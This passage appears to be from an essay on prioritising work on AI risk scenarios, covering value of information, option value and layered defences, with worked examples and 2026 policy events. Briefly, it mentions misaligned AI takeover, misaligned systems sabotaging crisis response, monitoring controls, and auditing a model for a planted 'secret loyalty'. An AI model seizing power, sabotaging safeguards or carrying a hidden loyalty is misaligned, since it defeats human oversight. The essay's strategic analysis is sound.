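| The government won't keep a model off the market | Wrong: it did so in June |
| The leading companies won't agree to external audits | Wrong: they agreed in September, with auditors due by 31 December |
| The government's June order won't make review before release compulsory | Right: the order made it voluntary |
| The September accord won't make audits a legal requirement | Right: it is voluntary, though it mentions possible future laws |

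A vague statement such as "AI oversight is politically impossible" combines all of these, so nobody can tell whether it has turned out to be false. The successes are also limited. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce a moral obligation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Hiring an auditor doesn't ensure that the auditor sees enough or that the company acts on bad findings.

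The accord also matters more for some scenarios than for others. The December announcement emphasised controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Those controls could help prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but they may do nothing to stop an executive from using obedient models to gain power.

Someone can be right about today's politics and still plan badly. Suppose a planner correctly thinks that the climate is hostile to regulation, and that each month there is a 5% chance of a major shift. The chance of at least one shift within a year is

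$$1-0.95^{12}\approx46\%$$

and within three years it is about 84%. A project that takes two years to bear fruit shouldn't depend on the climate staying as it is now.

Shifts can also go the other way. O'Brien (2026) recalls in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Assuming those guardrails were permanent would have been the same mistake as later assuming their absence was permanent.

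None of this shows that political outcomes are easy to influence. The plans for the June order followed the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The model's apparent ability to find software vulnerabilities led the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair to call an urgent meeting with bank executives. By September, calls for tighter guardrails were growing, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Campaigners may have added very little if the new capabilities and public alarm would have produced an accord anyway, but they may have added a great deal if they had helped to create the alarm or had persuaded officials that external audits were the right response. The accord is therefore good evidence that politics can change, but much weaker evidence of what additional campaigning would have achieved.

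### When optimism is the mistake

People can also overestimate their influence over a scenario, especially through a method they have invested in. When Anthropic wrote its first scaling policy in 2023, it hoped that reaching capability thresholds would create agreement about the risks and persuade governments and other companies to act. In 2026, it reported that this had mostly failed. The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so even its own staff were often unsure whether a model had crossed one. For biological risks, passing the quick tests was not strong evidence that a model was dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had appeared.

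Other hopes for the policy came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic introduced one of its stricter sets of safeguards at reasonable cost. A planner in 2023 would have been partly wrong to judge the whole approach either promising or hopeless.

Pessimists about strong federal oversight also had good reasons. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order on reviewing advanced models because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he signed in June cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models and called such oversight government overreach. Anyone who had worked for a year towards a compulsory 90-day review would have failed to get it, even though the politics of AI safety was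 moving in their direction.

Some pessimism about social change is based on history as well as current politics. One reader of Kulveit's post argued that people can deliberately advance science and technology, but that large social changes almost never take the form their planners intended. The reader's example was that Karl Marx would probably not have been happy with the Soviet Union. Another reader replied that a limited ability to steer is still some ability, and that society may have several stable outcomes to choose between. The historical argument is a good reason to doubt a detailed plan for a world with advanced AI, but it is a weaker objection to a narrow measure, such as requiring an audit, that only has to make one bad outcome less likely.

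Accusing others of avoiding a problem can also reflect optimism about it. Kulveit and Wentworth each believe that their colleagues neglect the problem they themselves consider crucial. They may be right, but anyone who overrates a favourite problem will also think that other people avoid it for bad reasons. A planner therefore shouldn't judge a scenario easier to influence just because someone accuses others of avoiding it. The planner should raise the estimate if there is a workable proposal, or a sign that the people who declared the problem hopeless had never examined it.

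Mistaken optimism is also easier to detect than mistaken pessimism. Anthropic could compare its hopes with more than two years of results and publish the disappointments. Nobody can do the same for a project that funders rejected as hopeless, because it has no results. The visible record will therefore contain many more failed attempts than missed opportunities, and a planner who learns only from that record will become too pessimistic.

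## When is it worth paying to find out whether a scenario can be influenced?

A planner who doubts that a scenario is hopeless can spend a little on finding out more before deciding whether to fund work on it. The value of information is how much better the planner expects to do by learning something before choosing. This value is zero if they would make the same choice whatever they learned.

Suppose a planner has a budget of 100 units. Work on a well-understood problem does 1 unit of good per unit spent. Work on a hard scenario has a 10% chance of doing 5 units of good per unit spent, and otherwise does nothing, so it does 0.5 on average. Spending the whole budget on the hard scenario would do an average of 50 units of good, compared with 100 for the well-understood problem, so tractability weighting rightly rules out direct work on the hard scenario.

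### A test that is always right

Now suppose the planner can pay 5 units for a study that shows for certain whether the hard scenario is tractable. If it is, they spend the remaining 95 units there and do 475 units of good. If it isn't, they spend them on the known problem and do 95. The expected total is

$$0.1\times475+0.9\times95=133$$

The study therefore raises the expected total by 33, although nine times out of ten it only confirms what the planner already believed. A small investigation can be worthwhile even when the odds are too low to justify direct work.

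Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard definition of the expected value of perfect information:

$$\text{EVPI}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a V_a(\theta)\right]-\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[V_a(\theta)\right]$$

Here $V_a(\theta)$ is the value of option $a$ if the facts are $\theta$. In the first term the planner learns the facts and then picks the best option, and in the second they pick without knowing the facts. In the example the difference is $140-100=40$, which is what a free study would add. But if the study is paid for out of the same budget, each unit spent on it would otherwise have done 1.4 units of good on average after the facts were known. So the planner should pay at most $40/1.4$, or about 28.6 units.

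The value of a perfect test is an upper limit on research spending, even though nobody can buy a perfect test of an AI scenario, as Barrett (2017) explains in *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). The planner can turn down a study that costs 30 units because it exceeds that limit, however good the study would be.

Barrett's own example compares two ways to make a global catastrophe less likely: tracking and deflecting asteroids for $7.5 billion, or stockpiling a year's food for everyone for $1.8 trillion. If the only risks are asteroids and comets, deflection is almost certainly better value, and perfect information is worth $400 million. Food stocks would also help after a nuclear war. Including that risk gives them an 80% chance of being better value, and perfect information is then worth $2 billion. The inputs are deliberately rough. (Barrett's formula can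 also give research some value when the best option stays the same, which may be why the first figure isn't closer to zero.)

The value of a study also depends on how many later decisions it can improve. Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, imagines a new drug that is equally likely to add two years of life or ten, when the established drugs add five. Doctors should prescribe the new drug, which adds six years on average, but a $5,000 trial would let them switch back if it turned out to be the weak kind. That is worth 1.5 years per later patient. At $100 per treatment, the $5,000 could instead have treated 50 people and added 300 years, so the trial pays for itself after 200 later patients. (Askell says 2,000, but her figures give 200.)

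Similarly, a funder with only 10 units shouldn't buy the 5-unit study, because the remaining 5 would do an expected 7 units of good, compared with 10 if the funder skipped the study. Ten such funders could sensibly share the cost. The study is also worth less if the hard scenario can absorb only a little money. If it could absorb only 20 units at the high rate, the most a planner with 100 units should pay for the study falls from 28.6 to 8.

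The 10% chance is a guess, so Iskandar recommends checking the value of information under every probability consistent with the evidence. The 5-unit study breaks even at about 1.3%. If anything from 2% to 15% is reasonable, the planner should buy the study, because the expected total ranges from 103 at the low end to 152 at the high end. If 0.5% is also reasonable, the expected total there is only 97, and the decision depends on which probability the planner uses.

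### A test that can be wrong

Real research gives imperfect information. Suppose the study comes back positive in 60% of cases where the scenario is tractable, and also in 10% of cases where it isn't. The chance of a positive result is then

$$0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.1=0.15$$

and a positive result raises the chance that the scenario is tractable to $0.06/0.15=40\%$. The hard scenario then yields 2 per unit on average, so the planner should switch to it. The expected total is $95\times(0.15\times2+0.85\times1)$, or about 109.

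If the false-positive rate is 30% instead, a positive result raises the chance to only about 18%. The hard scenario then yields 0.91 per unit, which is less than the known problem does, so the planner ignores the result and has wasted 5 units.

| Plan | Chance of funding the hard scenario | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| No study, all on the known problem | 0% | 100 |
| No study, all on the hard scenario | 100% | 50 |
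| Perfect study | 10% | 133 |
| Detects 60%, 10% false positives | 15% | 109 |
| Detects 60%, 30% false positives | 0% | 95 |

False positives reduce the study's value so much because the scenario is nine times as likely to be hopeless as tractable. If the study has a 60% chance of detecting a tractable scenario, it stops being worth 5 units once its false-positive rate passes about 21%. A funder should therefore be wary of hiring researchers who find a promising intervention in almost every scenario they study.

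The study in the last row isn't worth its price, but it would do no harm if it were free. The statistician I. J. Good proved that a decision is at least as good with free information as without it, and Pruss (2026) illustrates the theorem with bets on a coin. Pruss distinguishes being told the result of an earlier toss from having someone toss the coin again. That distinction matters for AI scenarios because a public study of power grabs could encourage them, as a loud campaign could.

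### What an investigation would look like

Questions like this belong to macrostrategy, research into how critical periods for humanity might go and which problems deserve priority. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* estimates that only dozens of people do such work on AI full time. These researchers can't run experiments on the future, so they rely on arguments, historical comparisons and rough estimates.

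A small investigation could involve listing the proposed interventions for a scenario, tracing how each would change the outcome, and identifying obstacles such as a missing method, determined opponents or too little time. Barrett suggests starting with only rough upper and lower bounds for many risks and remedies, then adding detail where the value of information is highest.

The scenario with the best prospects for direct work may not be the best one to study. *Prioritization when size matters* proposes ranking opportunities by $v^2+s^2$, where $v$ is the current estimate of good done per dollar and $s$ is how far further study is likely to move that estimate, measured as a standard deviation. It assumes that funders give in proportion to effectiveness, so an opportunity that turns out to be better than expected attracts more money. With a perfect study, the hard scenario in the example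 has $v=0.5$ and $s=1.5$, which gives 2.5. The known problem has $v=1$ and $s=0$, because there is nothing left to learn about it, which gives 1.

The funder and the researchers should agree beforehand what would count as a negative result. Finding nothing after a month is weak evidence if a month's work would usually miss a good intervention. In the example, a negative result from the study that detects 60% of tractable cases lowers the chance that the scenario is tractable from 10% to 4.7%. If the study detected only 20%, a negative result would lower the chance to about 9%.

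A stronger negative result would explain why the best proposals fail. For instance, researchers might find that they all need the consent of people who would be worse off, and that more money wouldn't help. A positive result should name an intervention, someone who could carry it out, and an estimated effect larger than that of the alternative use of the money. Finding only that an intervention is promising but needs more research wouldn't change the planner's choice.

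When a half-hearted pilot project fails, nobody can tell whether the idea or the effort was at fault. Nikola, tlevin and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Actual Value from “Info Value”*, describe a reading group whose attendance collapsed after they changed its format. They conclude that a project done "for the info value" provides that value only if people try to make it work, then analyse and share what happened.

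Finding out how often macrostrategy researchers are wrong is much harder. 80,000 Hours concedes that they often can't check their conclusions against reality, partly because the AI systems and political conditions they write about don't exist yet. It argues that the research has still been useful because it helped widen AI safety work beyond misalignment to risks such as engineered pandemics and disempowerment. That is good evidence that macrostrategy can change what people work on, but weaker evidence that the changes are for the better. A funder could learn a little about reliability by having two teams answer the same question independently.

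### When to stop

Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025) describe a formal stopping rule from medicine in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*. Researchers stop recruiting patients when the expected benefit of continuing no longer exceeds the expected cost. They calculate the stopping boundary before the trial begins and compare the results with it as they come in. If existing evidence favours one treatment strongly enough, the best plan is not to run a trial.

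Flight and colleagues applied the rule to data from past British trials. In a trial of surgery for upper-arm fractures, the rule would have cut expected recruitment from 125 pairs of patients to 73. Expected recruitment would have risen from 95 pairs to 166 in a trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, because researchers were still very unsure which treatment was better value. The rule only makes sense if results arrive while researchers can still act on them. Likewise, a study of an AI scenario needs to produce results before the funder commits the money.

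Suppose the planner in the example can keep buying independent studies for 5 units each, and each study detects 60% of tractable cases, with 10% false positives. If the first study is negative, they may as well stop, because even the best plan for further studies would add less than one unit to the expected total.

If the first study is positive, the hard scenario has a 40% chance of being tractable, and the remaining 95 units would do an expected 190 units of good there. A second study alone would not change the planner's choice, because a negative result would lower the chance only to 23%, and the hard scenario is the better choice whenever the chance is above 20%. But a planner who is also willing to buy a third study if the second is negative can expect about 196 units of good. The planner should therefore check good news more carefully than bad news, and plan several steps ahead. These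 figures assume that the studies make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if the same team does them all.

Few funders will calculate a boundary like this for an AI scenario, but they can set a spending limit, a deadline and the finding that would justify a second round. Individuals have to ration their time in the same way. *What if you're working on the wrong cause* compares a day spent learning about a cause to one pull of a slot machine's arm, and asks how many pulls to give a cause before moving on. *When To Find More Information* suggests investigating further if it would take under 10% of the time at stake and has, say, a 50% chance of changing someone's mind. Anyone who meets both conditions should probably investigate, but a smaller chance can also be enough. The perfect study in the example has only a 10% chance of changing the planner's choice, and it is well worth buying because,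 if it does, the hard scenario would yield five times as much as the known problem.

### Could this justify studying anything?

Almost any problem might turn out to be easier than it looks, but that possibility doesn't always justify more research, because some information is worth practically nothing. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* compares GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, with charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends because it thinks they do at least ten times as much good per dollar. It calculates that learning GiveDirectly's exact cost-effectiveness would be worthwhile only if the funding at stake were 7 trillion times the cost of finding out. GiveDirectly is almost certainly not the better option, so learning the answer is very unlikely to change where the money goes.

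The objection is stronger when there are many candidates. Suppose the planner has an endless supply of hard scenarios, each with an independent 10% chance of being tractable, and can buy a perfect study of any of them for 5 units. Each time a study finds a scenario intractable, another study is worth buying, by this calculation, as long as more than 17.5 units remain. An unlucky planner would pay for 17 studies and have 15 units left for everything else.

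That would still be a good plan if the 10% were accurate, but it would be a mistake to assign 10% to every scenario someone suggests. If only one in a hundred similar investigations has ever found something worth funding, the planner should start from 1%, and then even a perfect 5-unit study isn't worth buying. The planner also needs evidence for the size of the benefit, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing 1,000 units of good per unit spent would make almost any study look worthwhile.

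Research on a vague scenario may also never reach a conclusion. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes "deliberation ladders", in which each new argument reverses the one before. In one example, it first seems right to fund nanotechnology for its medical uses, then wrong because it could lead to new weapons. Funding it seems right again if that helps responsible people develop it first, unless they are already ahead and more money would only leave less time to prepare. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think the last one is final.

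If the answer depends mainly on when the researchers got tired and stopped, a positive result is about as likely for a hopeless scenario as for a tractable one, and the study isn't worth funding. Bostrom compares the problem to chess, where a program looks a limited number of moves ahead and then scores the position with a simple formula. Researchers can similarly limit their search by asking narrower questions. Asking whether anyone can prevent extreme power concentration may lead to an endless series of further questions, but researchers can test whether an outside auditor can find a secret loyalty planted in a particular model.

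### When the answer may arrive for free

A planner may not need to fund research into a question that will be answered later anyway. *Which questions can't we punt* argues that AI tools and growing public attention will eventually provide far more capacity for strategy research. That could make an extra study today orders of magnitude less valuable, unless it helps before then or makes the AI help arrive sooner. On this view, researchers should start with questions about the early part of the transition to advanced AI, even if later questions matter more. 80,000 Hours agrees that macrostrategy may get easier, but thinks it unwise to count on automating it soon, because AI progress is uneven and nobody knows how long the chance to act on each risk will last.

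In the example, a free and perfect answer that arrives in time gives an expected total of 140. If it doesn't arrive in time, the planner puts everything into the known problem and gets 100. Waiting beats the perfect 5-unit study only if the free answer has more than about an 83% chance of arriving in time. But the realistic choice today is an imperfect study, which has an expected total of 109. Waiting beats that study if the free answer has more than about a 23% chance of arriving in time.

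This is a strong reason to postpone research that would only inform distant decisions. It doesn't apply to a funder who has to commit the money next year, when waiting for a free answer would probably take five years.

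## What is gained by keeping the option to act later?

A planner may learn in five years that a scenario has become easier to influence, but the news will be useless if nobody has the skills, contacts or legal powers to respond. The expected gain from keeping a later choice available is called option value, a concept economists first developed for decisions about land and factories.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it. Someone who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but development is permanent. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, recalls that generations of analysts, himself included, had replaced the uncertain future benefits with their averages and compared the two plans once. If $B_D$ and $B_P$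 are the later benefits of developing and preserving, this comparison leaves out

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(B_D,B_P)\right]-\max\left(\mathbb{E}[B_D],\mathbb{E}[B_P]\right)$$

This difference is never negative, and it has the same form as the value of perfect information. But a study produces information now, whereas an option preserves the ability to use information that will arrive anyway. Fisher points out that the option and the information are useful only together, because someone has to learn something while there is still time to choose.

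Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% interest rate, building now brings in $300 more than it costs, so it is better than never building. But waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86.

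That $86 is a net figure. Being able to learn the price before building is worth about $114, and the year's delay costs about $27. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the measure environmental economists use gives the first amount, while the measure Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment gives the net gain.

Waiting can also be a mistake. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) shows that the option to wait is worth less if investing later will cost more. If the firm must invest now or never, it has no option to preserve.

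Uncertainty can even be a reason to invest sooner. *Options Approach to Capital Investment* (2009), a reposted article by Dixit and Pindyck, argues that companies should sometimes speed up investments that create further options. Its main example is research and development, since a firm that discovers something can decide later whether to build a factory around it. For a scenario that looks hard to influence, the same reasoning favours delaying a large campaign but starting early on whatever would make one possible.

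### A small capacity and a rare window

Suppose nobody can currently do anything about a scenario, but a window may open later, perhaps because a scandal changes the politics. If it does, spending 20 units will yield 100, but only if a small team with the right skills already exists. Keeping that team costs 3. The gain from using it is 80, so if $p$ is the chance of a window, the team is worth keeping when

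$$80p>3\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>3.75\%$$

If the team is usable only half the time, the threshold doubles to 7.5%. The table compares keeping the team with committing the whole 23 units in advance.

| Chance of a window | Commit everything now | Keep the team, then decide | Keep a team that is usable half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −21 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| 5% | −18 | +1 | −1 |
| 10% | −13 | +5 | +1 |
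| 30% | +7 | +21 | +9 |

At 10%, a planner who considered only the full campaign would correctly reject it, but it would be a mistake to reject the team as well. Most of the campaign's cost has to be paid only if the window opens, but a one-off comparison includes that cost whether or not it opens.

It is easy to set these thresholds too low. The 7.5% figure assumes that the team finds out whether it is usable before spending the 20 units. If it finds out only by spending them, the expected gain in a window falls from 40 to 30 and the threshold rises to 10%. The example also assumes that nobody could improvise without the team. If a hastily assembled group could have achieved 60 with the same money, even a perfectly reliable team adds only 40, and the threshold is again 7.5%.

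However, one team may serve several scenarios. If each of five scenarios has an independent 1% chance of a window to act, no single scenario justifies the team, but the chance that at least one window opens is about 4.9%, which is enough to justify it.

Nobody has good data on how often such opportunities arise. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) mentions Egypt and Israel, which became strategic partners in the late 1970s after several wars, and Britain and France, which became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of fighting. These cases show that hostile countries can come to cooperate, but not how often they do, because a list of reconciliations leaves out the pairs that stayed hostile.

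### What has to exist beforehand

Companies get their options to invest from technical knowledge, reputation and managerial skill, which Pindyck notes may take a long time to build. The equivalents for AI policy are trained people, trusted contacts, drafted laws and legal authority, none of which money can quickly replace.

Trained people can tell a workable proposal from one that only sounds good, and they may need years to think of a workable one themselves. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their fleets of nuclear-capable bombers and needed a way to prove they had done so. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for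 quite a long time.

Contacts matter because an official with a week to decide will mostly call people they already trust. Having a law already drafted saves time during that week, and drafting it may show that the idea doesn't work. Small legal clauses can also keep options open. Forethought suggests that new space laws could make any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks an advocate might meet little resistance to this while such claims still seem remote.

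Legal authority is the hardest of the four to improvise. In June 2026, the American government used a power it already had to put export controls on two Anthropic models. A government without such a power would have had to pass a law first.

### Which work should come early

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asks when people should do different kinds of work on risks that may be decades away. His main reason for delay is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

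Against this, he gives four reasons for starting some work early:

- Course setting: a field that is heading in the wrong direction wastes less if someone corrects it sooner.
- Self-improvement: skills, influence and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of later work, although recruiting too fast can make a movement unstable or change its values.
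- Serial depth: some research has stages that people must complete in order, so adding more researchers at the end won't help much.

Ord is least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. These are guesses, but even much smaller differences would support building general capacity before choosing a detailed plan, because trained people and political influence can be redirected to whichever problem turns out to matter.

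Early research on a specific problem can still be worthwhile if it shows whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other researchers. Ord later added, crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt, that people should do somewhat more direct work now as a hedge, because a risk that arrives early will still be neglected.

The essay's timetable needs updating. It recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work, which ended in 2024, and assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In the 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI and can't rule it out within nine months. By transformative AI he means AI capable of taking over the world or at least doubling the pace of scientific progress. Nearsightedness is therefore a weaker reason for delay than it was, and projects that take ten years to mature are riskier.

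Projects that take years to have an effect can still be worthwhile. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have an effect would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. He guesses that someone whose best project takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until events have begun, when only blunt responses will be possible. Planners who want an option in 2035 may have to commit resources to it without knowing whether they will need it.

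Growth makes early spending more attractive. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years. But communities can also shrink or lose interest, and growth in overall resources doesn't guarantee that anyone can respond to a particular scenario.

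### Decay and capture

The window example did not account for the passage of time. Trained people change jobs, officials retire, and a law drafted for today's AI systems may not fit later ones. Suppose the chance that the team is usable starts at 100% and falls by a fifth each year. If the window opens after five years, that chance is down to 33%, and the threshold rises from 3.75% to about 11%. If it opens after ten years, the threshold is 35%. Regular exercises and replacement staff would slow the decline but raise the cost.

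Powerful people may also take control of a capacity that others created to restrain them. A government with the authority to shut down dangerous AI projects could use it against a company that refuses to serve the ruling party. Forethought sees a related danger in plans to slow AI development by giving one country or one project a secure lead. The leader could slow down without being overtaken, but it might become extremely powerful, which would make autocracy more likely.

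Suppose a captured capacity does 200 units of harm when the window opens, and the chance of a window is 10%. The original team is then no longer worth its cost once the chance of capture exceeds about 18%. The harm could also come before a window opens, because whoever holds a legal power can often use it at any time. This risk is much greater for standing authority than for a draft law or a group of independent experts, so a cautious planner should prepare the authority and its limits together.

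One possible limit is an expiry date. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless someone renews them, and gives the example of Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and these took effect four years later. But an expiry date is weak protection against a ruler who controls the legislature, and it can end a useful safeguard just before people need it.

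### Will later decision-makers want to use the option?

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a much larger use of the idea, as a reason to prevent extinction even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good. The reasoning is that our descendants will know more than we do and can still choose extinction. The post replies that in the worst futures, nobody in charge would have the ability or the motive to make that choice. If they had both, those futures would probably not be so bad.

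Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, had made a similar point about settling space. They expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could today. They therefore consider this option value small, though they still favour reducing extinction risk on other grounds. Lukas Gloor, whom the forum post also quotes, thinks option value adds quite a bit to the case for preventing extinction, but not enough to settle it for someone who gives little credence to the more optimistic moral views.

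A commenter on the post correctly objected that its title is too broad, since the argument concerns extinction and not every attempt to keep options open. The same problem can still affect a small policy team. Suppose that when a chance to act comes, leaders are equally likely to be well-meaning or self-interested. Using the team's capacity is worth 20 under well-meaning leaders, who would have avoided most of the trouble anyway, and 180 under self-interested ones. The average is 100, as before. But well-meaning leaders are 90% likely to let the team use its capacity, and self-interested ones only 10%.

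The capacity is again usable half the time on average, so a planner might apply the 7.5% threshold. That would be a serious error. Under well-meaning leaders, the benefit only covers the 20 units spent. Under self-interested leaders, the net gain is 160, with a 10% chance of getting it. The expected gain in a window is therefore

$$0.5\times0.9\times0+0.5\times0.1\times160=8$$

and the threshold is 37.5%.

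Planners can respond by giving the option to people who will still want to use it. Another commenter on the forum post observed that the argument for option value works best when the same person keeps the option open and later uses it, and that humanity as a whole may choose very differently from any one of its members. Courts, opposition parties, rival companies or other countries might be suitable holders of a safeguard against a self-interested government. Forethought notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain, which could give them substantial bargaining power early in a rapid acceleration of AI progress. They wouldn't need an American leader's approval to use that power.

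A planner could also reduce the need for a later decision. Forethought suggests agreements that take effect automatically, such as limits on claiming resources in space that apply once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy. Automatic rules are somewhat less flexible, but they depend less on future goodwill, although someone still has to enforce them.

### When the scenario entrenches power

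Some scenarios would leave a small group in control permanently, for instance because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers now need. An early option is more valuable in these scenarios because there would be no second chance. If success in the window example were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, a reliable team would be worth having at a 0.3% chance of a window.

But the people gaining power have reasons to destroy the option. They can hire away the experts, repeal the authority or dismiss the officials who would use it. If the chance that the team is still usable halves every year, the threshold is still only 0.6% for a window that opens after one year, but it rises to about 10% after five years. After ten years, the team isn't worth 3 units even if a window is certain. So, other things being equal, an option against entrenchment is worth much more than an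 ordinary one if people can use it soon, and less if they have to wait.

This also changes when to use the option. Suppose an early warning has a 20% chance of being real, a response uses resources worth 20 units, and waiting a year would show for certain whether the warning is real. In an ordinary scenario, success is worth 100 units, and the capacity has an 80% chance of working now and 64% next year. Responding now loses 4 units on average, while waiting and responding only if the warning is real gains about 9. In an entrenching scenario, success is worth 1,000 units, but the capacity has a 50% chance of working now and 25% next year. Responding now then gains 80 units on average, compared with 46 for waiting.

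People facing entrenchment may therefore have to act on evidence that would normally be too weak. This means responding to more false alarms, which can harm innocent people and make later warnings less credible. In the example, waiting becomes better again if each false alarm does more than about 42 units of damage, not counting the resources used to respond. Measures that do little harm when the warning is false, such as an independent inspection, are thus much better suited to early use than an emergency seizure of a company.

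Some options exist only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that this is true of certain mutually beneficial deals. Two companies that each expect an even chance of dominating the economy might agree that the winner will give the loser a third of the proceeds. Once one company is clearly ahead, it has little reason to sign, so waiting to learn more would remove an option that waiting was meant to preserve.

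Early deals can lock in mistakes, so Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends limits on how much of the future anyone can stake, proof that the parties understand the terms, and ways to void deals that were clearly misconceived when made. An early deal to share power is probably better than one that plans in detail how to use it, because sharing power leaves more people able to object later.

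## Is it worth preparing for a crisis that may not be preventable?

Planners often judge how hard a scenario is to influence by asking whether anyone can stop it from starting. But people may still be able to limit a crisis once it has begun, or recover from it afterwards. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, treat these as separate layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. They write the chance of extinction as

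$$p=c\times g\times e$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the catastrophe happens, $g$ is the chance that it then becomes global, and $e$ is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. The formula also works for other permanent losses, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove, if $e$ is instead the chance that people never recover.

Suppose a crisis has a 90% chance of happening, a 40% chance of getting out of hand if it does, and a 25% chance of doing permanent damage after that. The chance of permanent damage is then 9%. If the best available prevention only lowers the 90% to 88%, that chance falls to 8.8%. A response plan that halved the 40% would cut it to 4.5%.

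Response work also does more good when the crisis is hard to avoid. Lowering the 40% to 30% removes 2.25 percentage points of risk if the crisis has a 90% chance, but only 0.25 points if it has a 10% chance. A planner who drops a scenario because the crisis looks likely and unstoppable may therefore be dropping the one where response work would help most.

Sometimes response is the layer where work has little hope of helping. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, very little would keep the damage from being global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. An opponent that defeats prevention, such as a would-be dictator or a misaligned AI system, can also sabotage the response. If prevention fails because of a powerful opponent, the other layers are probably in trouble too, whereas a failure caused by lack of a method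 or lack of time is little evidence about them.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the ability to coordinate a response. Mengesha still thinks that prevention dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, and argues only that additional effort may do more good elsewhere. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies do some planning for bad outcomes, though a company's plan for a revolt may do more to protect the company than the public.

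### Britain's influenza plan

When COVID-19 arrived, the British government's only pandemic strategy was one written in 2011 for influenza. Hallett (2024) describes its assumptions in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs. Planners expected half the population to fall ill and 2.5% of those to die if no treatment worked, or up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. They thought that the country almost certainly couldn't contain a new virus and that local measures would do little to slow it. So they aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

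The planners had thus judged one layer of defence hopeless and prepared for the consequences of losing it. Their strategy didn't mention suppression, which means reducing infections so sharply that the epidemic shrinks. In March 2020 the government tried exactly that, with a legal order to stay at home, and virtually abandoned the strategy. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that giving up on stopping the spread was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. (He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had some reason to blame the doctrine he inherited.)

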